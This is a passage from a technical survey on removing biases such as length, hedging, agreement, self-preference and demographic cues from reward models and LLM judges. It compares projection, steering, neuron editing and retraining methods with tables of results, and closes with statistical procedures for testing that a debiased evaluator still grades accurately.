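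Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often users are right. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions right on its own, and users are equally likely to be right whether or not the model is. Counting only the cases where exactly one of them is right, the edit to Skywork-Qwen-8B would be worthwhile if fewer than about 63% of users' suggestions were right. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, the threshold is about 12%, and few real users are right so rarely.

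Removing the agreement bias can't fully explain the result for AllenAI-Llama-8B, which still followed wrong suggestions half the time. On GSM8K, it followed them 88.7% of the time, up from 75.6% before the edit. The edit seems to have removed information about correctness. The way the direction was fitted may be partly responsible. When the suggested option is right, the replies that endorse it are correct and the others are wrong, so the direction partly captures correctness unless right and wrong suggestions are balanced.

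### What repeated projection shows

To test whether a single direction captures each bias, the researchers also ran one round of iterative nullspace projection on the last-layer activations. The table gives the range of AUROC across the five models for classifiers trained before and after the projection. "Style" is a reward model's tendency to favour text typical of a particular language model.

| What the classifier separates | First classifier | Second classifier |
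|---|---|---|
| Padded and concise answers | 0.837–1.000 | 0.509–0.770 |
| Hedged and direct answers | 0.812–1.000 | 0.516–0.561 |
| Positions in a list | 0.642–0.935 | 0.511–0.539 |
| Endorsing a wrong or a right suggestion | 0.491–0.771 | 0.378–0.534 |
| Styles | 0.659–0.850 | 0.534–0.621 |

One direction holds nearly all the linear information about hedging and, in most models, about length. The exception is Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, where the second classifier still separated long from short answers with an AUROC of 0.770. This suggests that this smaller model encodes length in several directions.

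For agreement, the classifier instead had to distinguish replies that endorse a wrong suggestion from replies that endorse a right one, and in most models it did only slightly better than chance. Harmful and helpful agreement look much alike at the last layer, so a linear edit there is unlikely to remove one without the other. But this doesn't show that agreement itself is nonlinear. Even if a single direction perfectly separated agreement from disagreement, erasing it could still damage the model's judgment.

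Fein and colleagues call length, hedging and position low-complexity biases and the other two high-complexity. Their table supports the high-complexity label less clearly for style, because one projection brought the classifier almost as close to chance for style as for position. Even when a cue is linear, erasing it may not remove the bias. Erasing the position directions from Skywork-Llama-8B hardly changed how much its accuracy varied with the position of the correct option on any of the four sets of multiple-choice questions.

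### Suppressing neurons instead of a direction

CIRM, a method from Shinoda and colleagues, edits individual neurons and leaves the rest of the network's computation in place. It targets five cues: length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the question, exclamation marks and bold text. For each cue, the researchers ranked neurons by how closely their activity at the last token tracked the cue across 500 examples. They then set the neurons at both ends of the ranking to their median values, so that their activity is the same for every answer. An automatic search chose how many neurons to set this way, which was about 21,500 in GRM, a reward model with two billion parameters, and 1,900 in the larger FsfairX.

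The researchers split the original RewardBench by whether the better answer had more or less of each cue than the worse one. They compared CIRM to two other methods, one that subtracts a fixed penalty per character and one that uses regression to estimate the effect of length on the score and subtract it.

| Model and correction | Better answer longer | Better answer shorter | Better answer has more paragraphs | Better answer has fewer paragraphs | All pairs |
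|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, none | 89.9% | 89.3% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
| GRM, length penalty | 88.1% | 91.0% | 89.5% | 92.6% | 89.1% |
| GRM, regression | 90.6% | 88.4% | 93.7% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| GRM, CIRM | 90.2% | 89.4% | 93.7% | 89.6% | 89.1% |
| FsfairX, none | 95.1% | 77.9% | 93.2% | 75.6% | 86.7% |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | 91.6% | 86.6% | 89.7% |
| FsfairX, regression | 93.5% | 86.0% | 91.6% | 87.0% | 90.1% |
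| FsfairX, CIRM | 95.3% | 78.0% | 93.7% | 74.9% | 86.8% |

In FsfairX, CIRM had almost no effect on length bias. The accuracy gap between cases where the better answer was longer and cases where it was shorter was 17 points both before and after the edit. Shinoda and colleagues present CIRM as avoiding the usual trade-off because it didn't lower accuracy where the better answer was longer. The simple penalty did lower that accuracy, by 1.7 points, but the trade-off was worth making for this model because accuracy rose by 7.2 points where the better answer was shorter and by 3 points overall.

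In both models, CIRM slightly increased the bias toward answers with more paragraphs. Accuracy rose when the better answer had more paragraphs and fell when it had fewer. The researchers suspect that the edits for different cues interfere with each other.

The stronger corrections can overshoot. The RM-Bench benchmark has easy pairs, in which the better answer is more elaborately formatted, and hard pairs, in which the worse answer is. The regression lowered FsfairX's accuracy on easy pairs from 88.4% to 59.6% and raised it on hard pairs from 49.8% to 80.1%. This reversed the bias, leaving it about half its original size, while overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%. CIRM changed accuracy on easy and hard pairs by less than a point each.

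### Retraining with a penalty

In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) retrain the whole reward model, so the readout can adapt. Their method, DIR, adds a penalty to the usual training loss, based on an estimate of the mutual information between the model's activations and the cue. Mutual information measures how much one reveals about the other, including through nonlinear relations. A small network is trained to predict from the activations which of two answers is longer, while the reward model is trained to make that prediction fail and still rank the pairs correctly.

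Li and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 10 for λ, the weight of the penalty. At λ = 0.1, the model behaved much like an ordinary reward model. Accuracy on RewardBench peaked at λ = 1 and dropped sharply at λ = 10, where length bias was lowest.

On RM-Bench, the same increase in λ from 1 to 10 raised the overall score from 69.4% to 70.2%. Accuracy rose from 47.9% to 64.4% on hard pairs but fell from 88.9% to 74.9% on easy pairs. So the measured effect of a strong penalty on accuracy depends partly on how often the benchmark's better answers are also longer or more elaborate.

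DIR also did well on a sycophancy test, though the cue in that test was much easier to separate from correctness than the one Fein and colleagues used to test erasure. Li and colleagues inserted "Yes, you are right." into 40% of the training pairs, putting it in the preferred answer 70% of the time. When they added the phrase to the worse answers in the test set, DIR was 88.6% accurate and an ordinary reward model was 82.6% accurate. On unaltered test pairs, the figures were 87.4% and 84.4%. The phrase has no bearing on whether an answer is right, whereas in the test by Fein and colleagues, agreeing with the user meant giving a particular answer.

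### Costs of erasure and costs of any correction

Any successful correction lowers accuracy on pairs where the bias favoured the right answer. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) show this in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, although their method doesn't erase a direction. They train a small network to predict the reward model's score from length alone, then retrain the reward model so that its scores don't correlate with that prediction. With a model built on Gemma 2 9B, accuracy fell from 80.9% to 69.1% where the better answer was longer and rose from 47.6% to 66.4% where it was shorter. Overall accuracy rose by about a point. A Qwen model showed the same pattern, but its overall accuracy fell by 0.4 points.

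Zhao and colleagues argue that the drop on the first group is not lost ability, since a grader that always picked the longer answer would score 100% there. They are probably right about much of the drop. But they also acknowledge that people often want detailed answers, so some of the lost accuracy may have come from recognizing answers that were actually better.

Methods that separate quality from the cue before training face the same difficulty. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) train a reward model only on learned variables that are statistically independent of the cue. When they varied how often a phrase of agreement accompanied the right answer, their model's lowest accuracy was 63%, compared with 47% for an ordinary model. But if good answers are longer on average, requiring independence from length also discards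 some information about quality. Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, a length penalty made a model's answers shorter but also overconfident and less accurate.

The loss of calibration in Skywork-Llama-8B, by contrast, comes from the projection itself. Removing the bias towards "high" only requires removing the average bonus, but projection also removes every difference between answers along the same direction, and the frozen readout can't recover those differences from elsewhere. Where the confidence label is plain text, an engineer could instead measure the average bonus for each label and subtract it from the score. In the invented example, this would leave model A with advantages of 1 and −1 and model B with 2 and −2, so both would be calibrated. This correction only works if software can reliably detect the cue in the text, which is easy for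 a fixed label but harder for hedging in a writer's own words.

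## Removing self-preference and surface-cue biases from LLM judges

Researchers who try to correct LLM judges usually edit a middle or late layer, so the effect is harder to predict than in a reward model edited at the last layer. Most of these experiments also steer the judge with a fixed vector instead of projecting a direction out.

### Steering a judge away from its own summaries

*Breaking the Mirror* (Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether steering could stop a judge from favouring its own writing. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, and another model, GPT-3.5, each wrote one-sentence summaries of 1,000 news articles. Llama then chose the better summary of each article. One prompt hid who had written the summaries, and another told Llama which one was its own. The researchers ran every comparison in both orders and discarded those in which the order changed the verdict.

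To separate bias from real differences in quality, three judges from other model families (Phi-4, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) voted on each pair, and the majority choice served as the gold label. This gave three groups of verdicts:

- Unjustified self-preference: Llama chose its own summary, but the gold label favoured GPT-3.5's.
- Justified self-preference: Llama and the gold label both favoured Llama's summary.
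- Correct preference for the rival: Llama and the gold label both favoured GPT-3.5's summary.

The study leaves out the fourth combination, in which Llama wrongly preferred GPT-3.5's summary. An edit that reduces Llama's preference for its own writing should make that mistake more common.

One of the two methods used to build the steering vectors, contrastive activation addition, subtracts the mean activation for biased verdicts from the mean activation for unbiased ones.

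The second method finds the vector by gradient descent. It adds a trial vector to the activations at layer 14 and adjusts it over 20 steps to make Llama more likely to choose GPT-3.5's summary and less likely to choose its own. The fitting examples were the unjustified verdicts in which Llama was most confident.

For comparison, the researchers also tried warning Llama about self-preference in the prompt and fine-tuning it on the gold labels. The table shows the share of Llama's original verdicts that each method reversed. An ideal correction would reverse 100% of the verdicts in the first column and 0% in the other two.

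| Correction | Unjustified self-preference | Justified self-preference | Correct preference for the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive vector, authorship hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Contrastive vector, authorship shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimised vector, authorship hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Optimised vector, authorship shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |
| Warning in the prompt | 0% | 100% | 88% |
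| Fine-tuning | 49% | 11% | 8% |

A general push towards the other summary would reverse both justified and unjustified self-preference and leave votes for the rival unchanged. The contrastive vector came much closer to that pattern than to the ideal one. With authorship hidden, the steered Llama chose GPT-3.5's summary in 97% of cases where its self-preference had been unjustified, 87% where it had been justified and 77% where it had correctly voted for GPT-3.5. Llama kept some sensitivity to quality, since it switched less often when its self-preference was justified. But a push towards the rival can't explain why 23% of the correct votes for GPT-3.5 switched to Llama, so the vector must have disturbed something else.

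The way the researchers fitted the vectors probably explains much of this. They fitted the optimised vector only on examples where the rewarded choice was to switch to GPT-3.5's summary, and included none where Llama should keep its own. The contrastive vector has a similar weakness if the unbiased verdicts were mostly votes for GPT-3.5, because it then captures the difference between Llama choosing GPT-3.5's summary and choosing its own.

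The activations may also contain little that separates the two kinds of self-preference. In both, Llama rates its own summary as better, and they differ only in whether that rating is correct. If the activations clearly encoded when Llama was wrong, it would probably have made fewer of these mistakes. Fein and colleagues had the same difficulty with reward models, where harmful and helpful agreement with the user looked much alike.

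Barzdukas and colleagues instead take the 97% as evidence that self-preference is at least partly linear, and the reversals of good verdicts as evidence that it spans several directions or is partly nonlinear. They may be right, but a single direction for "choose my own summary" would produce much the same reversals. They also show that steering brings Llama's average probability of choosing its own summary close to the share of pairs in which the gold judges preferred it. But the average can match even when the individual verdicts are wrong, for example if a judge should choose its own summary in 50 of 100 pairs and chooses it in the other 50 instead.

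The researchers say the order of the summaries is a major confound for the contrastive vector, despite their filter. When the prompt hides authorship, Llama answers only "1" or "2", so a vector can easily encode a preference for one digit. All three example pairs in the paper list Llama's summary first. If the test pairs did too, a push towards "2" would look exactly like a push towards the rival's summary. The researchers recommend scoring summaries one at a time in future work.

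The figures for the warning prompt are hard to take literally, because they would mean that a mild reminder made Llama contradict the gold labels almost every time. The last two numbers in that row may instead be the shares of verdicts that stayed the same, which would mean the prompt changed very little. The same could be true of the optimised vector with authorship shown, which would then have reversed about a fifth of each group. The figures for the contrastive vectors don't raise this doubt, because the researchers discuss them as reversals.

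Other studies also suggest that a simple instruction does little. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that telling models to be "neutral" or "neutral and unbiased" usually didn't reduce self-preference at all.

Fine-tuning corrected only half of the unjustified verdicts, but it did far less damage to the good ones. It used direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make a preferred answer more likely than a rejected one. Unlike the optimised vector, the fine-tuned model was trained on all three groups, so its training included examples of verdicts to leave alone. The comparison may make fine-tuning look better than it is, because the researchers describe training on all the examples in the three groups and may have tested on the same ones.

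The experiment is small. It covers one judge, one rival and one kind of text. People checked the gold labels for only 283 verdicts, which were apparently all the verdicts in the three groups. They disagreed with more than half of the gold labels in the unjustified group, so even the 97% is an uncertain measure of corrected mistakes.

### Measuring self-preference on answers of equal quality

An engineer could avoid some of these problems by fitting the vector on pairs in which neither answer is better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built such pairs to measure the bias in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used a ten-point scale to score 20 models' answers to 100 questions. The researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by at most 0.25, or one scoring step. They then measured how often a judge chose its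 own answer and compared that rate with a baseline from pairs that didn't include its answers. When three experts sorted a deliberately difficult sample by quality, their groupings matched the automatic labels for 79.8% of pairs.

More capable judges didn't reliably show less self-preference, and some showed more. Asking judges to compare answers on one aspect of quality at a time reduced the bias by 31.5% on average. This required only a new prompt, so it is a better baseline for steering than a general warning. But the reduction was measured on pairs of equally good answers, which have no correct winner, so it doesn't show whether judges stayed accurate when one answer was better.

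### Steering against surface cues

Xu and colleagues studied judges that score one answer at a time, so the order of answers can't bias the scores. They took 4,500 answers to questions from nine benchmarks and added seven kinds of cue: a named source, wordiness, other reviewers' opinions, citations, emotional tone, claims of careful revision, and the author's social identity. Each cue had a favourable and an unfavourable version, such as a note attributing the answer to GPT-4 or to GPT-2.

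Four of the cues were notes attached to an unchanged answer. For the other three, a language model edited the wording or inserted citations without changing the content. Human raters compared original and altered answers for six of the seven cues and found no meaningful difference in quality, so a change in the judge's score is good evidence of bias.

All seven judges reacted more strongly to unfavourable cues than to favourable ones. Llama 3.1 8B gave the original answers an average of 5.84 out of 10. Adding a note that most reviewers disliked the answer lowered this average by 1.56 points, but a note that most reviewers liked it also lowered it, by 0.46. So an engineer can't assume that favourable and unfavourable versions of a cue move a judge's scores in opposite directions.

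The researchers estimated the bias directions using only pairs in which the cue had changed the score by at least two points. This creates a problem like the one in the self-preference experiment. The activations in those pairs differ both because of the cue and because the judge is about to give a different score, so the direction can capture both.

The shifts in activation also varied from answer to answer. At layer 25 of Llama, the main direction accounted for 39% to 47% of this variation, depending on the cue, and five directions accounted for 84% to 89%. The researchers conclude that each bias occupies three to five dimensions. Projecting out one direction could make the average activations with and without a cue equal, but the activations for many individual answers would still be shifted.

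To test whether the directions affect scores, the researchers added them to the activations for unaltered answers. They compared each cue's direction with the directions for other cues and with random ones, all of the same length. The table shows how far the score distribution moved, in points on the ten-point scale.

| Unfavourable cue | Its own direction | Other cues' directions | Random directions |
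|---|---|---|---|
| Other reviewers' opinions | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Author's identity | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Missing citations | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| No careful revision | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |

Steering with random directions had little effect, so the shift doesn't come from disturbing the model in general. Steering with a different cue's direction had 39% to 45% of the effect of using the cue's own. The directions are therefore partly specific to each cue and partly shared, and steering against one cue is likely to change how the judge responds to others. The shared part might also help the judge mark down answers that really are bad. An engineer could check this by comparing the bias directions with the average difference in activation between correct and incorrect answers.

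### How strongly the judge was steered

For the reverse test, Xu and colleagues subtracted the bias direction for answers whose scores an unfavourable cue had lowered by at least two points. Steering closed 62% of the gap between the biased and original scores for missing citations, 61% for reviewers' opinions and 52% for lack of revision. On held-out answers, it closed 54%, 51% and 45%. Asking a language model to rewrite the answer without the cue closed only 9% to 15% of the gap.

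A strong enough vector can move any score, so the researchers set two limits. At least 93% of the judge's outputs had to be valid whole numbers from 1 to 10, and the steered scores had to keep a minimum rank correlation with the judge's scores for the unaltered answers. The researchers searched for the strongest effect within those limits.

For each cue, the minimum was the rank correlation that the rewriting method achieved: 0.77 for lack of revision, 0.74 for citations and 0.56 for reviewers' opinions. The best steering for that last cue reached 0.67, which means many answers still ranked differently than before the cue was added. With a fixed minimum of 0.85 for all three cues, steering closed 38% to 45% of the gap. As the researchers increased the vector's strength on unaltered answers, the ranking broke down before the outputs became invalid, so valid scores don't guarantee that a judge's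 ranking is intact.

Restoring the original score is not evidence that the judge agrees with gold labels. Both the target score and the minimum rank correlation come from the judge's own scores for unaltered answers, including its mistakes. Suppose the judge gives a wrong answer 7 out of 10 and an unfavourable note lowers that to 4. Steering the score back to 7 counts as a success, although 4 was closer to what the answer deserved. Many of the questions have known answers, so the researchers could have measured accuracy directly, but they didn't need to for a test of causation.

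An engineer using the method would also need to know which answers to steer, because the test included only answers already known to have lost points. A simple classifier based on the bias directions could help. On three benchmarks it hadn't been trained on, it had an AUROC of 0.82 for predicting which answers the judge would mark down, compared with about 0.63 for a language model that read only the text. The engineer could also send the flagged answers to a person instead of editing the judge.

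### Erasing race and gender in hiring decisions

The best results for editing an LLM judge come from a study where the cue was irrelevant to quality by design. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had language models read CVs and decide whom to interview. They compared versions of the same CV with names suggesting a different race or gender. In a simple test, instructions not to discriminate kept the bias close to zero. When the prompt also described a real company or asked for only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates were up to 12 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates. The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

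The researchers estimated one direction for race and one for gender from a separate set of artificial decision scenarios. Because they grouped these texts by race or gender and not by the model's verdict, the directions should contain little information about the verdict itself. At each layer, the researchers took the difference between the group means, divided each entry by its standard deviation, and rescaled the result to length one. They then edited every token's activation h at every layer:

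h′ = h − (u·h − b)u

Here u is the bias direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along it. This edit sets each activation's position along u to b, while ordinary projection sets it to zero. If the groups average 40 and 42, projection moves a typical activation by about 41, and this edit moves it by about 1. Both remove all differences along u, but this edit keeps activations near the values that later layers normally receive. In early tests, setting the position to zero left Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

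The edit doesn't guarantee linear guardedness, because dividing by the standard deviations turns u away from the exact difference between the group means. It still reduced the bias to below 2.5 percentage points in every setting, and usually below 1, in all four models the researchers edited. It also reduced bias when the CV gave no name but listed an alumni group at a historically Black college. The researchers contrast these results with an earlier attempt by others to erase race from two smaller models, which removed about half the bias and worked poorly with new prompts.

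The loss of general ability varied by model. Scores on the MMLU exam questions fell by 0.10 points for Mistral Small 24B, 0.48 for Gemma 2 27B, 1.11 for Gemma 3 27B and 3.71 for Gemma 3 12B. The last drop is large for an edit that removes only two directions per layer, and the damage might be greater on harder tasks.

In settings without bias, the average share of candidates accepted changed by at most 1.8 percentage points. This suggests the models stayed about as strict on average, but they may have chosen different candidates. A model could reject ten good candidates, accept ten weak ones in their place, and keep the same acceptance rate. The CVs had no gold labels for who deserved an interview, so the study can't show whether the models still recognised the better candidates.

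### Training judges to resist cues

Zhou and colleagues trained judges on examples of bias instead of editing their activations. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, covers 12 biases, including length, citations, formatting, confidence and agreement with the user. To build it, they took pairs of answers that people had ranked and added a cue meant to mislead the judge, usually by putting it in the worse answer and removing it from the better one. For most cues, a strong model then checked that the better answer was still better.

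For training, GPT-4o wrote additional bad answers that contained a chosen cue and subtle errors. The researchers first used about 100 examples per cue to teach an LLM judge to reason about bias, then rewarded correct verdicts through reinforcement learning. They trained reward models to score the good answer above the original bad answer and all the new ones at once.

The table compares this bias-aware training with ordinary training. Bias sensitivity is the share of originally correct verdicts that a cue overturned. The other columns show percentage accuracy, first on JudgeBiasBench pairs without the cue, then with it, and then on four general benchmarks.

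| Evaluator and training | Bias sensitivity | Without cue | With cue | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RMB | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen judge, none | 26.9 | 71.8 | 61.4 | 68.3 | 37.1 | 59.3 | 45.8 |
| Qwen judge, ordinary | 20.7 | 73.1 | 64.9 | 80.4 | 53.4 | 61.6 | 61.8 |
| Qwen judge, bias-aware | 10.8 | 72.1 | 77.4 | 79.7 | 49.7 | 60.7 | 59.3 |
| Qwen reward model, ordinary | 33.3 | 77.0 | 56.9 | 89.9 | 60.9 | 71.0 | 69.8 |
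| Qwen reward model, bias-aware | 12.2 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 90.6 | 58.3 | 71.6 | 71.3 |
| Llama reward model, ordinary | 31.2 | 79.8 | 60.0 | 89.4 | 60.6 | 72.1 | 67.3 |
| Llama reward model, bias-aware | 9.3 | 77.2 | 83.7 | 89.9 | 56.6 | 73.0 | 70.1 |

Zhou and colleagues report that bias-aware training largely preserved general accuracy, and their table mostly supports this. The trained Qwen judge was 11 to 14 points more accurate than the untrained one on three of the four general benchmarks, and 1.4 points more accurate on the fourth, RMB. But most of that gain came from the training in general, since the judge scored 0.7 to 3.7 points lower on each benchmark than one trained the same way without the bias examples. The two reward models improved on three of the four benchmarks.

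All three evaluators lost 2.6 to 4.0 points of accuracy on JudgeBench, the general benchmark on which they scored lowest, so bias-aware training may reduce accuracy most on hard comparisons. But bias can be reduced without this loss. When the researchers trained the Qwen reward model on the same bias examples with the ordinary method, which compares two answers at a time, its bias sensitivity fell to 14.4% and its JudgeBench accuracy rose to 63.1%.

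After bias-aware training, all three evaluators were 5 to 6.5 points more accurate when the cue was present, whereas a judge that ignored the cue would be equally accurate with and without it. The evaluators may have learned to treat the cue as a sign of a bad answer, since most of the training examples put it in the worse answer. Part of the rise may also come from the benchmark itself, because the check by a strong model could have removed the altered pairs that were hardest to judge. Testing the evaluators on pairs in which the better answer contains the cue would help separate these explanations. A judge that had learned to penalise citations, for example, would do worse when the correct answer cites its sources.

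## Testing whether a debiased evaluator still grades accurately

An engineer can test an edited evaluator by running it and the unedited version on the same answers, then comparing both sets of verdicts with gold labels. A careless version of this test can pass an edit that has ruined the grading. A thorough one has seven steps:

1. Set aside test questions before fitting the bias direction. This catches an edit that works only on the texts used to fit it.
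2. Get gold labels from a source that doesn't share the evaluator's biases. Otherwise, mistakes that the evaluator and the labels have in common count as correct verdicts.
3. Group the comparisons by whether the cue appears in the better answer, the worse answer, both or neither. This catches an edit that has reversed the bias.
4. Count the verdicts that the edit corrects and the verdicts that it breaks. This catches a general shift that fixes the targeted mistakes at the expense of good verdicts.
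5. Repeat the edit with random directions that change the activations by the same amount. This catches effects that any disturbance of that size would have.
6. Include hard comparisons. This catches the loss of abilities that easy comparisons don't require.
7. Check the size of the scores as well as their order. This catches lost calibration.

### Counting corrected and broken verdicts

The experiment on steering a judge away from its own summaries measured how often each kind of verdict changed, but the effect on accuracy also depends on how common each kind is. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's 1,000 times. It chooses its own answer 500 times, rightly in 350 cases and wrongly in 150. It chooses the rival's answer the other 500 times, rightly in 450 cases and wrongly in 50, so it is 80% accurate overall.

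With authorship hidden, the contrastive vector that Barzdukas and colleagues tested reversed 97% of unjustified self-preferences, 87% of justified ones and 23% of correct votes for the rival. Fine-tuning reversed 49%, 11% and 8% of the same three groups. The study doesn't report how many wrong votes for the rival were reversed, so the table gives a range of 0 to 50. The other entries are expected values, so some aren't whole numbers.

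| Verdict before the edit | Number | Correct after steering | Correct after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly chose its own answer | 150 | 145.5 | 73.5 |
| Rightly chose its own answer | 350 | 45.5 | 311.5 |
| Rightly chose the rival's answer | 450 | 346.5 | 414 |
| Wrongly chose the rival's answer | 50 | 0 to 50 | 0 to 50 |
| All verdicts | 1,000 | 537.5 to 587.5 | 799 to 849 |

Steering corrects all but 4.5 of the 150 targeted mistakes, but it lowers the evaluator's accuracy from 80% to between 54% and 59%. It corrects at most 195.5 verdicts in total and makes 408 correct verdicts wrong. Fine-tuning corrects fewer than half of the targeted mistakes but keeps accuracy at about 80% or higher.

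The 97% also overstates how much bias steering removes. Each time steering reverses a correct vote for the rival, it creates a new unjustified self-preference. There are 103.5 of these new cases, so the total falls only from 150 to 108. Fine-tuning leaves a similar total of 112.5. An engineer who checks only the verdicts that were originally biased will miss the new cases. The steered judge also chooses its own answer in at most 20% of comparisons, even though that answer is better in 40% of them.

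An edit raises accuracy only if it corrects more verdicts than it breaks. Let e be the share of verdicts that were wrong before the edit, f the share of those that the edit corrects, and g the share of correct verdicts that it breaks. The break-even condition is

e × f = (1 − e) × g

In the example, steering breaks 51% of the correct verdicts and corrects between 73% and 98% of the wrong ones. At those rates, it would raise accuracy only for a judge whose original error rate was above a threshold somewhere between 34% and 41%. For fine-tuning, the threshold is between 13% and 20%. The more accurate a judge already is, the harder it is for an edit to raise its accuracy. If a judge is 95% accurate and an edit corrects half of its mistakes, accuracy still falls if the edit breaks more than 2.6% of the correct verdicts.

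A judge that samples its output at random will reverse some close verdicts between runs, even without an edit. In a group that contains only mistakes, every reversal looks like a correction. Chandrahas (2026) warns in *evalci* that a model's results can vary between runs by more than the reported gap between two models. Running the unedited judge twice shows how many reversals to expect from chance.

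### Grouping comparisons by the cue

A test of an edit meant to remove length bias needs some pairs where the extra text adds nothing and others where it adds something the reader needs. Soumik (2026) built both kinds for *Judging the Judges*. In 50 pairs, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and an unbiased judge should have called a tie. In another 25, one answer broke off early, so the longer answer was better.

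On the expanded pairs, Llama 3.3 70B chose the longer answer 44 percentage points more often than the shorter one, while Claude Sonnet 4 chose the shorter answer 12 points more often. In the other 25 pairs, one answer was incomplete, and all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time. If an engineer erased the length direction from Llama, its 44-point gap should shrink towards zero, and its accuracy on the 25 pairs with an incomplete answer should stay high.

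Twenty-five pairs are too few to establish the second result, since a single verdict changes accuracy by 4 points. A judge can also notice that an answer stops abruptly without being able to tell whether an answer is complete. A more demanding test would remove a necessary step and rewrite the surrounding text to hide the gap. The engineer also needs pairs in which the worse answer is longer. Reporting accuracy separately for each group lets users calculate overall accuracy for their own mix of answers.

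### Paired tests and non-inferiority tests

Since both versions of the evaluator grade the same comparisons, only the verdicts that changed can show which version is more accurate. McNemar's test uses these alone. If the edit had no effect on accuracy, a changed verdict would be equally likely to be a correction or a new mistake, like heads or tails. With k corrected and m broken verdicts, the exact p-value, as given in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), is

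P = min{1, 2 × Pr[Binomial(k + m, ½) ≤ min(k, m)]}

Suppose an edit corrects 30 verdicts out of 1,000 and breaks 45. Accuracy falls by 1.5 points, with a p-value of about 0.11, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The edit may still be harmful, because a small test will rarely find a significant difference. In Soumik's study, 400 comparisons could detect only differences of at least 4 to 5 points.

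A non-inferiority test starts by assuming that the edit has lowered accuracy by at least a chosen margin, and the edit passes only if the data show that a loss that large is implausible. Following the rule in *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026), the engineer subtracts the original model's accuracy from the edited model's and calculates a lower confidence bound for the difference. With a margin of 2 points, the edit passes if this bound is above −2.

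In the example, the standard error of the difference is about √75/1,000, or 0.87 points. The one-sided 95% bound is therefore −1.5 − 1.645 × 0.87, or about −2.9 points. The same edit passes with a margin of 3 or 5 points and fails with a margin of 2. (This assumes the comparisons are independent. If many of them share a question, the engineer should calculate the standard error from the variation between questions.)

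A smaller margin requires more comparisons. If an edit changes 7.5% of verdicts but has no real effect on accuracy, the engineer needs roughly 1,200 comparisons for an 80% chance of passing with a 2-point margin, and about 4,600 with a 1-point margin.

### Choosing the margin

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) defines the margin as the largest difference that doesn't matter in practice. The engineer should set it before seeing the results, because otherwise they could choose one wide enough for almost any edit to pass. In *PRISM* (2026), a study of edits to models that use software tools, the researchers added a 7-point margin at a reviewer's suggestion after inspecting the main results. The paper therefore labels that analysis exploratory.

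An observed loss can't serve as a margin either, because it doesn't determine how much loss is acceptable. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) audits claims that compressing a model leaves its accuracy intact. It first used the largest benchmark difference in each source as that source's margin, but later withdrew these margins for that reason.

Fein and colleagues allowed a loss of up to 5 points on RewardBench 2. The largest average loss was 0.8 points, so their finding that average accuracy held up probably doesn't depend on using such a wide margin. But they chose 5 points because that is roughly the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard, so an edit could drop the best model to about fifth place and still pass. For Skywork-Llama-8B, which was 89.4% accurate, losing 5 points would mean 47% more mistakes.

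The choice of margin matters more for individual models. Erasing the length direction lowered AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy by 1.9 points. The edited model passed the test at a 5-point margin with a p-value between 0.001 and 0.01, which implies that the 95% bound on the loss was at least 3.5 points, so it would have failed at a 3-point margin. The test is almost meaningless for DeBERTa because the unedited model was already close to guessing and could lose all its ability and still pass.

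*Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses a margin of 2 points because that was about the smallest difference it could detect with 2,000 items. The paper acknowledges that this margin reflects measurement precision, not the consequences of a mistake, and recommends a smaller one where wrong actions would do serious harm.

An engineer could instead base the margin on the edit's expected gain. Erasing length raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on padded correct answers by 19.3 points. Suppose the same gain holds in use and one comparison in ten involves such an answer. The gain then adds 1.9 points to overall accuracy, so the edit is worthwhile if accuracy on the other 90% of comparisons falls by less than about 2.1 points. The measured loss of 1.9 points is just within this limit, but the test can't rule out a loss above it.

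### Random directions, hard comparisons and calibration

Removing a random direction shows how much the disturbance from editing can change a model's behaviour by itself. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) projected a random direction out of all 80 layers of a language model. In two sets of 50 responses, the number showing the behaviour under study went from 21 to 19 in one set and stayed at 23 in the other. At least 42 of the 50 texts in each set changed, so the edit affected the model's output but hardly changed how often the behaviour appeared.

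As in the part-of-speech experiment, though, a random projection may change the activations too little to be a fair control for erasure. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested steering vectors against three increasingly strict controls:

- Random vectors of the same length rule out the size of the vector as the explanation.
- Vectors fitted with shuffled labels rule out the examples and the fitting method, because they keep both and break only the link to the behaviour.
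- Vectors matched for how much they disturb the model's output on unrelated prompts rule out general disruption.

All three had almost no effect on the target behaviour, while the real vectors had a clear one.

For an evaluator, the engineer should also record how many correct verdicts become wrong under each control. Suppose erasing the bias direction makes 45 correct verdicts wrong. If random edits that change the activations by the same amount make about 40 wrong, most of the damage comes from disturbing the model, and a smaller edit might avoid it. If they make only five wrong, the bias direction probably carries information that the evaluator uses to grade correctly.

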